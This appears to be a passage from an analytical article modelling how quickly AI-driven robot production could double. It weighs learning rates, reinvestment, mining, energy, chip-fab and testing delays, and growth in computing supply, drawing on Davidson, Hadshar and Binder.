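The one-off gain saves more time than the steeper curve because it shortens the first doublings, which take the longest. A 2.7-fold gain would match a 30% learning rate over ten doublings. From the seventh doubling onwards, each doubling is faster on the 30% curve than after the tenfold gain, but by then too little time remains for the steeper curve to catch up.

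A one-off gain saves much less time if it arrives late. If factories have to double their output five times before AI can learn ten times as much from each robot, the gain saves about seven months instead of more than two years.

A steeper learning curve matters more for how fast growth eventually becomes. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to a week after about 18 doublings at a 20% learning rate, 11 at 30%, or 14 at 20% with a tenfold one-off gain. Weekly doubling would begin with roughly 200 million robots at the 30% rate, compared with 20 billion at 20% without the one-off gain. It would still begin later at 30% than with the one-off gain, because the 14 doublings in that case would take less time in total.

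The estimates for these later doublings are not very reliable. At a constant 20%, the first ten doublings take 4.5 years and the next 20 take about six months. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation ends with robots doubling in less than a second. Something would stop the acceleration before then, and even a modest obstacle changes the result. The three-month minimum in the table cuts the time saved by the tenfold gain from 2.3 years to 1.8.

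The calculation also assumes that the economy uses everything it produces to build more robots and factories. Societies today reinvest only about 20% of output, as a co-author acknowledged in the article's comments, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. The ten doublings would then take 22 years at a normal learning rate, or 11 after the one-off gain. How much people consume could therefore matter more than whether AI makes the learning curve steeper.

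### How fast the first doubling could be

The starting point of one year is just as important, and newer work has tried to support it better. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated American economy could double its output roughly every year. According to AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, this would need no further breakthroughs. In a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself if labour were no longer a constraint.

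A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers an economy reorganised for growth. Such an economy could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, use more labour in place of machinery, and choose the cheapest production method from any period since 1947. Binder's central estimate of its maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

These savings come from rearranging known methods, so they require no learning. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings at an ordinary 20% learning rate would take 2.2 years, almost the same as if the first doubling took a year and each unit produced ten times as much learning. A very fast expansion therefore doesn't require AI to raise the learning rate, though it does require robots that can replace human workers.

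As Binder notes, most economists expect much less, usually predicting that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. The calculations also give a maximum rather than a forecast. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview, Binder defends annual doubling even under heavy regulation. But the person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

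One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is more sceptical about the robots themselves. They expect that going from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots will take 10 to 20 years, and they think current humanoids are nowhere near that prototype. They point out that Waymo has working self-driving cars but still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. The 4.5-year calculation leaves out this slow phase because it starts with 100,000 capable robots and factories that can already copy themselves.

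### Waiting for mines, factories and test results

In the comments on the Forethought article, a critic argued that mines take too long to develop: more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, another 1.8 for planning and permits, and 2.6 for construction. A co-author replied that a delay doesn't set a minimum doubling time. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, the economy can start eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

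The burden of delays in opening mines rises quickly with the rate of growth. If a new mine takes three years to start producing, keeping up with annual doubling means always having seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If output doubles every four months, the ratio is 511. An economy would have to put a huge amount of work into mines that weren't yet producing anything, and a small error in forecasting demand would leave it with far too many or far too few. Binder also finds that construction delays matter more at higher growth rates. Robots could build a mine faster by working day and night, but they would also have to shorten the rest of the process, including exploration.

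Energy could impose a similar delay. Another commenter cited studies in which solar panels took one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another set, and a wind turbine took about six months. Factories powered only by their own new solar panels would therefore need at least one to four years to double. But these figures describe current technology, and existing power stations could support the first doublings. A third commenter pointed out that duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in days using sunlight, so physics allows faster doubling.

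Production of advanced chips may be harder to speed up. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers doubling it a plausible main bottleneck, but doubts that this would prevent a fairly fast expansion. TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process to high volume. Companies could build more fabs for existing processes in less time, but their robots would then have to run on older kinds of chip.

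Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories, machines or infrastructure could have a worse learning curve than robots and hold back everything else. Suppose half the initial cost of doubling output falls by 30% with each doubling and the other half by only 10%. Ten doublings would then take 4.9 years, longer than if all costs fell by 20% per doubling. Raising the learning rate for robots is much less useful if the costs of mines and power lines fall slowly.

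#### Learning from old results

Slow tests also delay learning. If a test takes three months, engineers can use test results only from units made at least three months earlier.

A three-month delay in getting results hardly matters when output doubles every year. At a 20% learning rate, costs would be about 6% higher than if results arrived immediately. If output doubles every month, however, cumulative output three months ago was only an eighth of what it is now. Costs would be nearly twice as high, which would cancel most of the savings from a tenfold gain in learning per unit. The factory would have made most of its robots before it could use the data from making them.

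A chip fab faces roughly this delay even before reliability tests. Robot assembly gives faster feedback, so its learning could keep up with output at growth rates where a fab's learning would fall far behind. Faster analysis would remove only part of the fab's delay.

### More researchers, shared knowledge and more computing

A superintelligence would not be limited by the number of researchers that companies employ today. In the two-factor learning curve, cost falls by 10% for each doubling of output and 11% for each doubling of research. If AI suddenly increased research effort a thousandfold, or by ten doublings, cost would fall by 69%. Ten doublings of the robot population would then take 1.4 years instead of 4.5.

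Those exponents are only an example. A thousand times as many researchers would also need far more laboratories to test their ideas. If they had to share the existing equipment, they would spend most of their time on analysis and simulation. But the increase would be valuable even if it didn't continue. If the research effort then grew only in step with output, the learning rate would return to about 20%, but the expansion would keep the gains already made.

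AI could also share what it learned among factories. Suppose ten companies each made a tenth of all robots and learned nothing from one another. If AI gave every company the experience of all ten, each would have ten times as much to learn from, and costs would fall by 52%. Real companies already copy rivals, buy the same machines and hire one another's engineers, so they would gain less. Still, pooling knowledge is a realistic way to get a large one-off gain without superhuman insight. Companies could also do it early, when it would save the most time.

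#### Can computing keep up with the robots?

The best argument for a lasting change in the learning curve's slope is that an industrial explosion would produce more computers as well as more robots. To hold the learning rate at 30% instead of 20%, learning per unit would have to grow by about 50% with each doubling of output. If that learning came from simulated trials, the total number of trials would have to triple each time the number of robots doubled. If computing supply only doubled along with the robots, the number of trials per robot would stay the same, and the learning rate would remain at 20%.

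Better chips and algorithms could make up the difference at first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and that computing per dollar from chips doubles about every two years. A reader thought four or five years fitted the recent chip data better, and one of the two agreed. Together, these trends multiply the computing a fixed budget buys by between 2.3 and 2.8 a year. If spending on computing also doubled with the number of robots, the number of trials would rise about fivefold during a one-year doubling, well over the threefold increase needed.

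That would stop being enough as growth accelerated. Once the number of robots was doubling every month, the same trends would add only 7% to 9% per doubling. The number of trials would then rise by a factor of about 2.2 with each doubling, so the learning rate would fall back towards 20%.

These simulated trials would need to be good substitutes for physical ones even early on. Another commenter suggested that computing power could be a bottleneck, because simulations accurate enough to avoid most experiments might need far more than exists today. In that case, AI would have to learn mainly from real factories until those factories had produced enough chips.

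Ordinary learning could also slow down. If the passage of time accounts for half of a 20% learning rate when output doubles yearly, the ten doublings would take 4.9 years instead of 4.5, because less outside knowledge would arrive during each of the later, shorter doublings. If better AI instead doubled learning per unit every year, on top of a full 20% learning rate, the ten doublings would take 3.2 years, the same as with a 30% rate. Most of that saving would come in the first few doublings, while each still took long enough for AI to improve noticeably. After that, the learning curve would stay steeper only if AI progress sped up along with factory growth.
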